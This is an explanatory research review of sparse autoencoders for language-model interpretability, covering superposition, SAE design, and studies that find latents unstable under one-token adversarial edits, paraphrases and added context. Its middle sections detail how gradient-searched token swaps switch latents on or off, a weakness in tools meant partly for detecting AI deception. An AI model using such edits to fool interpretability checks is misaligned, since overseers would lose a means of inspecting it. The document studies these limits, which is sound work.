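# Adversarial fragility and whether sparse autoencoder features are a model's own units

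## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for their features to be canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal state into a handful of ingredients from a very long list. People can often label an ingredient, for example as "Arabic script" or "a string of DNA letters". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow, and researchers in the field have high hopes for them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, listed detecting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by AI agents among the uses that success might make possible.

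Such hopes depend on the assumption that the ingredients belong to the model and not to the procedure that extracted them. The absence of a "deception" ingredient is reassuring only if the model has no other way of representing deception. A good deal of evidence now counts against this assumption, but the assumption combines several claims, and a finding can refute one without refuting the others.

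### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token with an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many SAEs work on activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

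In some parts of the network, each number in an activation is the output of a neuron. Some neurons have a clear meaning on their own, but most in language models seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. There is even less reason to interpret single numbers in the residual stream, because one could transform all its coordinates with an invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, without changing the model's behavior.

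The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a model represents each property of the input as a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the properties present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. So a model can store more properties than it has dimensions, provided it still works when their directions overlap somewhat.

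The overlap produces false readings, called interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours that have to fit into two dimensions. Their directions can be placed 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also works through. If only red is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the red direction gives 1, and measuring along green and blue gives −1/2 each, although neither is present. Here the interference is harmless, because a later layer that cuts off negative values recovers exactly 1, 0, 0. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the same layer recovers the right colours at half strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no procedure can distinguish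 that input from a blank one.

Superposition therefore helps only when properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five properties through two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

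It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they first appear. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties sit at right angles and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both properties, even though there are as many neurons as properties. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which a single on-off neuron represents four mutually exclusive properties that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one property, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so minimizing loss leads to the polysemantic neuron. SAEs are premised on superposition, so a reader who doubts it also has reason to doubt the rest.

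### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the premise holds, interpreting an activation means working out which directions went into it and with what weights, knowing neither beforehand. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. There are far more possible weights than numbers in the activation, so the problem is tractable only because nearly all the weights are zero.

An SAE approaches the problem with two matrices. From an activation h it computes a code z, and from the code a reconstruction ĥ:

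z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code has one entry for each item in the SAE's dictionary, and almost all the entries are zero on any given token. The columns of W_dec, written d₁, d₂ and so on, are directions in the space of activations. Written out, the two equations say that

h = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 entries, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Few entries are in play at a time: in a family of SAEs for the small model GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, somewhere around 40 are active on an average token.

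Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small over many millions of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The squared error favours faithful reconstruction, the penalty S(z) favours codes with few or small entries, and λ sets their relative weight.

SAE designs differ most in σ, the function that turns the raw scores W_enc h + b_enc into a code. With ReLU, an entry fires whenever its score is above zero, and a penalty on the total size of the code keeps the number of active entries down. With TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, the k highest-scoring entries fire and the rest are set to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. In the JumpReLU design from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), an entry fires when its score passes its own learned threshold, and the penalty counts how many entries fire.

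A separate threshold is used because of interference. When a property is absent, its entry's score is low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets some false positives through. Lowering all the scores removes them, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate the property when it is present. TopK and JumpReLU both avoid this tradeoff, though with TopK, whether an entry fires on a token depends on the other entries' scores.

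The SAE's loss contains no term for what the model does next with the activation, so an SAE could in principle describe regularities in the training text that are present in the activations but play no part in the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because they were concerned that a stronger method might recover structure that the model cannot access.

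A dictionary could also score perfectly on reconstruction error and sparsity even if nobody can learn anything from it. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry per token, by having an entry for every point in the space.

### Latents, features and the hope of a true list

Lieberum and colleagues call the entries that an SAE learns "latents" to distinguish them from the features that supposedly make up the model's representations, and note that earlier papers used "feature" for both. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, still defines a feature as the activation of a single latent. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. This interpretation is a substantive claim about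 the model, but using the same word for both makes it sound like a definition.

A latent here means one learned entry in an SAE's dictionary. It consists of an encoder rule that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature is a property that the model represents or uses. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or none. It can also have the right direction but the wrong rule for firing.

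A feature is harder to define than a latent. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, because it counts *cat plus car* as a feature when it seems to be a mixture of two features, *cat* and *car*. The second, "a property that humans understand", is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They worked with the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but conceded that it was slightly circular. The definition matters because asking whether a latent matches the true feature assumes that there is a fact about what the true feature is.

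Early SAE researchers hoped that a canonical set of features existed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed that a set of directions which sparsely reconstructs the activations might recover "the network's features". Bricken and colleagues went further and conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. They said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

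*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes this hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no other set has an equal claim, complete if nothing is missing, and atomic if none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. For example, a latent for "blue square" is not atomic if the model represents blue and square separately. They argue that SAEs fall short of this standard, based on experiments that move latents from one SAE to another and decompose the latents of one SAE using another.

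Canonicity is a property of a whole dictionary. It can fail because the dictionary is incomplete, or because a different dictionary would do as well, even if many of the individual latents track something real. Calling a dictionary non-canonical is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it arbitrary, which would need further argument.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that an SAE has found a model's features could mean any of the following.

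- Recurrence: if researchers train the SAE again from a different random start, the same latents come back.
- Correspondence: the latents match the entries of some true list of features.
- Use: the model's later computation reads what the latents pick out, and acts on it.
- Stability: a latent keeps its meaning when the input changes slightly, so that it goes on firing while the property it supposedly stands for is still there.

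Recurrence is the easiest to check and probably the easiest to overinterpret. Bricken and colleagues took the reappearance of similar latents across separately trained models as a sign that features are "real", but added that the learning process itself might consistently produce them. A biased method can return the same wrong features every time. Disagreement between training runs is safer to interpret. It shows that training does not reliably find the one true set of features, because runs that all found it would agree. Theorists would like identifiability, a guarantee that independent trainings recover the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Even that would give correspondence only if real activations met the proof's assumptions.

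A latent can correspond to a property that the model doesn't use, because a property can be perfectly recoverable from an activation even when no later layer uses it. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, therefore separate identifying a direction from showing that it drives behaviour. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows a typical procedure, which sets one latent to zero, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, runs the rest of the model and checks how the output changes. A changed output shows that the direction matters, but not that the latent is the unit the model works with, because changing a "blue square" latent will also change the output of a model that represents only blue and square, as separate features.

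Five findings make up most of the case against treating latents as the model's own units, and they fall unevenly across these claims.

SAEs that differ only in random initialisation learn different latents. This seed-dependence is direct evidence against recurrence. It also weakens the case for correspondence, because at most one of several conflicting dictionaries can be the true list.

Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one, is a problem for correspondence. A broad latent that splits was not atomic, and if the splits depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher picks, the list of latents was not unique. Splitting is weak evidence about use, because intervening on the broad latent might well affect the model, and so might intervening on each of the narrow ones.

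In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs in its category because a more specific latent fires instead. This is a subtler failure of correspondence, since the general latent looks right wherever it fires and its errors are in the inputs it misses. Absorption also affects stability, because replacing one word with another from the same category could turn off the general latent even though the category hasn't changed.

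Reconstruction error bears on completeness, and it is the only one of the five that also bears directly on whether the model uses the latents, because the model's later layers receive the whole activation, including the part that no latent describes. For the other four, evidence about use has to come from interventions. Splitting and seed-dependence, for example, don't show that the model ignores its latents.

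That leaves latent fragility, where a small change to the input alters which latents fire although the meaning stays nearly the same. Fragility is primarily evidence about stability. Whether it is also evidence against correspondence depends on how far the model's own activation moved, which can't be determined from the latents alone. If a one-word edit did change what the model represents, a faithful latent should have switched too.

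## Changing the input: how small edits alter which latents fire

The most striking evidence that latents are fragile comes from adversarial edits, which are small changes to a text found by searching for ones with a particular effect. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that one such edit, to a single token of a prompt, was usually enough to replace most of the latents that fired. They also argued that the language model's own activations hardly changed. If both claims are right, the instability comes from the SAE, and its latents are a poor guide to what the model represents. There is good evidence for the first claim, but much less for the second.

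### What one token can do

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE. They drew pairs of unrelated texts from four datasets: harmful instructions and harmless questions (AdvBench), business and sports headlines (AG News), positive and negative film reviews (SST2), and machine-generated sentences about the arts and about science. They used 200 pairs for each combination of dataset, model and SAE. After each text they added "The previous sentence is about" and read the latents at the end of that phrase, where the model needs information about the whole sentence to continue.

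They measured similarity between two codes z and z′ as the share of top latents in common:

overlap = |top_k(z) ∩ top_k(z′)| / k

Here top_k(z) is the set of the k most active latents, and k is the number of latents that fire on the second text of the pair. The two texts had to start with an overlap below 30%, or 35% for Gemma 2 2B.

Li and colleagues used gradients to choose one token, which either replaced an existing token or was added at the end of the text. They ran this search separately for every position and averaged the results, so their figures describe a typical position rather than the most vulnerable one. An untargeted edit only had to move the latents away from where they started, while a targeted edit had to move them towards those of the unrelated text. Some edits aimed to change the whole set of active latents (the population level), and others to switch one chosen latent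 on or off (the individual level).

With a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for Gemma 2 9B, untargeted edits to the harmful instructions cut the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%, and targeted edits nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept only 24% of its top latents when "UITableView" replaced "Depot". Changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. The other models and datasets showed similar trends.

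At the individual level, the search could change over 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activation on the original text. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, which never fire. If so, the failure is weak evidence about how robust working latents are.

They also tested latents that already had clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. One of these fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio against a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from firing on "hurled". If the latent stands for verbs of this kind, it should still have fired, because the verb hadn't changed. But it had also fired on "radio" and "post" in the same sentence, so such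 verbs are at best part of what it detects.

### Whether the model changed too

The main evidence that the model stayed stable comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Here, each probe answers one yes/no question about the texts in a dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a headline is about business. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. Li and colleagues then ran each one on 600 edited texts and counted false negatives, where the probe misses a topic that is present. The false negative rate rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points, and by less than one point in half of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The researchers also asked the models to summarise the edited texts, and the summaries rarely reflected the inserted token.

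So the broad topic survives in the activations, but the activations may still have changed a lot. The code depends only on the activation, so if the code changed, the activation must have changed too. A topic probe is badly suited to measuring how much, because it scores the activation along a single direction and compares the score with a threshold. It doesn't detect movement at right angles to that direction, or movement along it that doesn't cross the threshold.

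Suppose a perfect SAE lists 100 features for a headline, and an edit really does replace 75 of them but leaves "business" in place. The probe's output stays the same while the overlap falls to 25%, even though the SAE has made no error. Li and colleagues observed roughly this result. A yes/no probe is far coarser than a list drawn from 131,000 latents, so the probe would look more stable even if both were equally faithful to the activation.

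A fairer comparison would use the latents to answer the same coarse question. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a yes/no classifier for harmful prompts on the latents, froze it, and then altered the prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a format or making small edits to words and punctuation. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.90 under every kind of alteration, and between 4.2% and 9.5% of its decisions changed. On a separate set of prompts, the same kinds of alteration switched off between 13% and 49% of the active latents on average.

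A classifier built on latents can therefore look fairly stable even when edits change which latents fire. Mei and Ma's figures are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Mei and Ma used ordinary edits and counted all changed decisions, whereas the probe control gives the net change in one kind of error. But they still undermine the inference from a stable probe to an unstable SAE, since the latents could also count as stable if judged by a classifier built on them.

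The comparison also needs a fine-grained measure of how far the model's raw activation moved, such as the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the edit. Li and colleagues do not report one, nor do they apply the same search to neurons or to a dictionary of random directions. If the activation had turned by a few degrees while three quarters of the latents changed, the case against the SAE would be strong. If it had moved halfway to the activation for an unrelated text, the change in latents would be justified. If a random dictionary lost just as many active entries, the fragility would probably be a property of sparse codes in general, regardless of what the SAE had learned.

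Some of Li and colleagues' other results suggest that the edits did change the model's activations. Edits found on one model also altered the latents of another, though less strongly. The two models have different SAEs, so an edit that only exploited a quirk of one SAE would probably not have transferred. This evidence is weak, since adversarial images also transfer between image classifiers. Stronger evidence is that untargeted edits worked better in deeper layers. Li and colleagues attribute this trend to the language model rather than the SAEs, saying that minor changes to the input can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. That explanation is plausible, but it is in tension with the claim that the edits leave the activations largely unchanged.

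*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares latents with raw activations more directly, though it uses single words, not edited texts. It ranks the members of a category, such as kinds of bird, by similarity to the category word, first using the overlap between active latents and then using the cosine similarity of the activations. The latent ranking had almost no correlation with human judgements of which members are typical, but it matched the activation ranking more closely, though imperfectly. Similarity measured from latents can therefore differ from human judgements partly because similarity measured from the model's activations does too.

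### Edit distance and meaning

Even if the activation moved a long way, this would count against the model's stability only if the text still meant the same thing. Li and colleagues need an assumption here, because nobody can measure the distance between two meanings directly. They assume that for any two texts x and x′,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d_c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other, d_c is the distance between their true concepts, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. In other words, edit distance tracks meaning.

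Every one-token edit has d = 1, so swapping "film" for "movie" and inserting "not" must both change the meaning by an amount between L₁ and L₂. For the assumption to hold, L₂ has to be large enough to cover a complete reversal of meaning, and then it no longer implies that one-token edits change the meaning only slightly.

Several of the successful edits do change the meaning. A headline about declining defenses describes a different event from one about declining sales, and "Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut" barely means anything. "UITableView" is a name from iPhone programming, and a faithful dictionary ought to reflect its presence in a business headline. It is less clear whether three quarters of the earlier latents should also stop firing, because the model may process a headline containing code as a different kind of text.

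The synonym control avoids most of this difficulty. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of an input, each with one word swapped for a synonym. The top latents for these versions overlapped with the original's by 66–73%, depending on the model and SAE. So about three in ten of the top latents change even when nobody is trying to change them, which seems meaningfully more than a synonym should change in a list of concepts.

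However, the synonym swaps didn't flip any of the individually chosen latents. The ones chosen for switching off were the most active latents on the original text, so the losses must have come from less active ones. This is fairly reassuring for someone who reads only the few strongest latents, but less so for an auditor who treats a weaker latent not firing as evidence that something is absent.

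### Commas, context and adjectives

Mei and Ma measured the effect of ordinary edits on a larger scale, using 27 SAEs on eight language models and 1,000 short English prompts. Each edit left a target phrase intact, and they compared the latents at its last token, so the token was always the same. The table gives the average share of the original latents that stopped firing. The examples all start from "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", but each figure averages over many edits of the same kind.

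| Kind of edit | Example | Latents that stop firing |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Put "The office window was closed before lunch." in front | 47% |
| Distracting context | Put a note about bicycles in front, with an instruction to ignore it | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | Put "Restate and answer this same request:" in front | 45% |
| Format wrapper | Put "Prompt:" in front | 48% |
| Punctuation | Add a comma after "tickets" | 19% |
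| Word substitution | Replace "Maya" with "Olivia" | 13% |

Stray punctuation switched off more latents than word substitution did, even though changing who buys the tickets arguably changes the meaning more. The effect on latents therefore doesn't match how big a reader would judge the change to be.

The change in the latents may still reflect something in the model. When Mei and Ma blocked attention from the rest of the text to the inserted context in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the latents' response fell to less than a tenth of its former size. Most of the change had therefore reached the target phrase through the model's own attention, which carries information between tokens. The latents were responding to information that the model had mixed into its activation, whether or not that information mattered to the request.

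Bolik and colleagues made a more specific prediction: if latents work like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should have the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, put each phrase into the template "This is a …", and compared the latents at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents disappeared, and the loss grew as they added more adjectives.

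SAEs don't have to behave this way. When Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features, sufficiently wide ones kept the latents for one feature active after a second was added. A TopK SAE with a fixed number of active latents can't do this, because each new latent has to replace an old one. The result on real text is good evidence against reading a set of active latents as a list of an object's properties.

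Some latents stop firing when "This is a shovel" becomes "This is a yellow shovel", but this is weaker evidence that the latents for *shovel* itself are unreliable. The noun no longer comes straight after "a", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. The lost latents scored slightly lower than the ones that stayed on automated interpretability, a test of how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. That fits the idea that some of them tracked things other than the object, but it doesn't show how many did.

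### Latents that miss text they should fire on

The tests so far count how many latents change, regardless of what each one represents. Testing whether a latent keeps its meaning requires holding constant the property that makes it fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this without describing the property in words. They collected 15 passages on which a latent fired and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

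Most latents did well, but in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, some that looked interpretable did not. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Their labels described where they fired accurately enough, but didn't show how many relevant passages they missed.

The new passages might lack whatever the latent responds to. Tian and colleagues checked this with a blinded comparison, in which human judges saw several passages that activated a latent and rated how well another one fitted in. The judges rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the others, against 83% of genuine activating passages. They judged only one of the 62 failures unrelated. The sample is too small to separate the two percentages with confidence,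 but the latents seem to have failed to fire on text that a person would group with the activating passages. A latent could still be responding to a pattern that people overlook.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The same decline appeared in seven SAE designs on two smaller collections. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages, and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut to a short snippet. This removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-entry SAEs and 79% in the largest. The remaining latents are relatively common and simple, so the averages may well overstate the dictionaries' sensitivity.

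Rarer latents seem less likely to keep firing when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase, using TopK SAEs for GPT-2. For latents that fire on at least half of all activations, the rate was 0.998 in a small SAE and 0.956 in a larger one. For latents that fire on 0.5–5% of activations, it was 0.650 and 0.585. On a new set of 1,712 text pairs, the rate for the rarer latents in the larger SAE was only 0.467. The latents most likely to stop firing were those that had barely made it into the top k.

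The two studies disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries and slightly higher sensitivity when more latents were active at once. Huang and colleagues varied the two factors separately and found that width made almost no difference, while raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 cut the sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497. The results may differ because of the latents and SAEs they chose, since Huang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries and averaged the activations over each text before encoding them. Whatever the reason, it is too early to assume that either trend holds for SAEs in general.

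Paraphrase is also an imperfect test. Huang and colleagues note that some rare latents may track details of wording or syntax, which a paraphrase changes on purpose. Such a latent should stop firing. Counting this as a failure assumes that the latent was supposed to track meaning, and often the only reason to think so is its label.

### "Reasoning" latents that follow surface cues

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) mainly questions whether "reasoning" is the right label for the latents that have been given it. Several groups had looked for reasoning latents by comparing text that works through a problem step by step with text that doesn't, and picking the latents that fire more on the former. But step-by-step text also contains many words like "wait" and "let", and a latent for those words would pass the same test.

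Ma and colleagues begin with a mathematical argument for why SAEs might prefer the vocabulary. They write an activation from reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and g is the reasoning itself, a random vector spread evenly over m other directions, with an average squared length of 1. (They write m as k − 1.) They give the SAE every advantage: all the directions are at right angles, and each has its own entry in the dictionary. A penalty of λ on the total size of the code then shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

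Take a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.6. The cue loses 0.3 and keeps 0.7. The reasoning has the same overall strength, but it is spread over a hundred coordinates of about 0.1 each, and nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. Their theorem says that the expected squared length of what survives is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√m / (2b)

Here u = 3, so less than 0.3% of the reasoning part survives. The argument depends on reasoning being spread over many directions. If a model represented reasoning along a single direction, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue.

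The experiments used the 100 latents in each setting that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, and identified the words on which each latent fired most strongly. Inserting a few of these words into ordinary text raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

That headline range includes some small effects, because Ma and colleagues counted a latent if its mean activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under whichever of several insertion methods worked best for it. In the 14 combinations they describe most fully, between 23% and 66% of the candidates rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. A few words are therefore enough to explain much of the behaviour of many, but not all, supposed reasoning latents.

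The next test covered 248 of the latents that the inserted words had not activated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent detected, wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text to keep it from firing, with up to ten rounds of attempts per latent. None of the 248 was classified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

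This standard is very strict. Ten rounds of deliberate search can show that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text, and a latent that tracked reasoning nearly all the time could still fail. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning might be distributed across many latents, or that some latents might mix cues with aspects of reasoning. The study does establish that firing more on reasoning text is poor evidence that a latent represents reasoning.

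This doesn't show that these latents are irrelevant to the model's output. Ma and colleagues amplified three of them in a small steering experiment and describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. But accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. These large drops may only mean that adding a big vector to an activation disrupts the model, and it's hard to say more without a comparison using random vectors of the same size.

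A latent that detects "wait" may do so reliably and look fragile under paraphrase only because someone labeled it a reasoning latent. Such mislabeling probably explains some of the apparent fragility in paraphrase tests, and better labels would remove that part without any change to the SAE.

Some abstract labels hold up when the wording changes. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for latents that correspond to personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each trait. After another language model paraphrased the whole dataset, the selected latents still separated positive from negative examples. The latent for conscientiousness fired on 349 positive examples and 20 negative ones. The separation was weaker for openness, whose latent fired on 208 positive examples and 113 negative ones. These totals don't show how often a latent that fired on a text failed to fire on its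 paraphrase, so a latent that is a useful statistical indicator of a trait can still be unreliable on any particular sentence.

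## Why latents switch: the model, the encoder and overlapping directions

A latent switches on or off when the activation crosses a boundary that the encoder's weights define. A small edit could cause this for any of three reasons. The edit might move the model's activation a long way. The encoder, which computes the whole code in one step, might have the boundary in the wrong place. Or the dictionary might contain directions so close together that a tiny movement changes which of them fits the activation best.

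In the first case, the SAE may not be causing the switch. The topic probes that Li and colleagues used are too coarse to test this, so most of the evidence comes from theory and from small networks whose true features are known.

### When the model's own activation moves

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is the interference that superposition causes. Suppose a feature is absent, and 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the absent feature's reading. Raising all of them by that much adds 0.5, and the feature now looks half present. Ordinary inputs rarely do this because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can search for inputs that do.

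Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms in toy networks of this kind. Gorton and Lewis also found an effect in the other direction, as training the networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features per dimension.

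Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker, because nobody knows how to control the amount of superposition in a real model. They used SAE reconstruction error as a proxy. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions of the classifier more accurately at the same sparsity, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that attack-resistant networks discard fine detail, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct however much the remaining directions overlap. They also found that, after the network's third block, adversarial images activated two to four times as many latents as clean ones. Interference would cause this, but so might giving the SAE activations unlike any it was trained on.

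Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction. Their toy network compresses an input x into a few dimensions, h = W_e x, and scores each class c by w_c · h. The perturbation that most effectively moves an input from class s to class t is then

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Under this formula, the attack changes each part of the input in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, even if that part has nothing to do with either class. A standard attack algorithm found perturbations that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, and so no need for superposition, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. The success rate of attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose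 from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of directions.

Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers trained on photographs. In a ten-class model with a two-dimensional bottleneck before the output, the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on unrelated classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Part of this difference is nearly automatic, because a push towards "car" has few possible directions in two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim it is necessary.

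All of this concerns toy networks and image classifiers, where an attacker can change every input value slightly. Someone editing text has to swap whole tokens, so the explanation may not fully apply to language models. If it does, the one-token edits that replace most of the active latents may work by creating real interference in the activation, which a faithful SAE should show. The latents could then describe the activation accurately but misrepresent the model's computation, because a later layer may remove the interference. There is some evidence that SAEs filter out part of what attacks rely on. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that routing activations through an SAE made language models less susceptible to adversarial text.

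### What a one-step encoder gets wrong

Even when the model's activation is stable, the encoder may represent it incorrectly. The earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions helps separate the information the model loses from the information the SAE loses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers this arrangement with strengths that amount to red 0.7, green 0.5 and blue 0.3. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel, so the activation is identical to one for red 0.4, green 0.2 and no blue, and no method can distinguish the two cases from the activation.

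A good solver would return red 0.4 and green 0.2, which rebuilds the activation exactly. The SAE that Cui and colleagues analyse instead measures the activation along each colour's direction and sets negative readings to zero. The readings are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so it returns only red 0.3. Green is present in the activation, but its reading is exactly at the threshold. If green's strength rose from 0.5 to 0.52, its latent would switch on.

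Different encoder weights could fix this case but not every case. The score for red should be the same whether red appears alone or with green, so its weights must be at right angles to the green direction. For the same reason, they must be at right angles to the blue direction. No direction in a plane is at right angles to both, so no single set of weights gives the right answer for every pair of colours. Yet every activation has exactly one correct code as long as at most two colours are present.

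O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version for encoders that apply one linear map and then one simple nonlinear function, as standard SAEs do. If two or more features can be active at once, and there are more features than dimensions, such an encoder can't recover every sparse code, even where an unrestricted method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, after amortised inference, which means learning a quick rule for producing answers instead of solving each problem separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a form of amortised inference. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how large the errors are on typical text.

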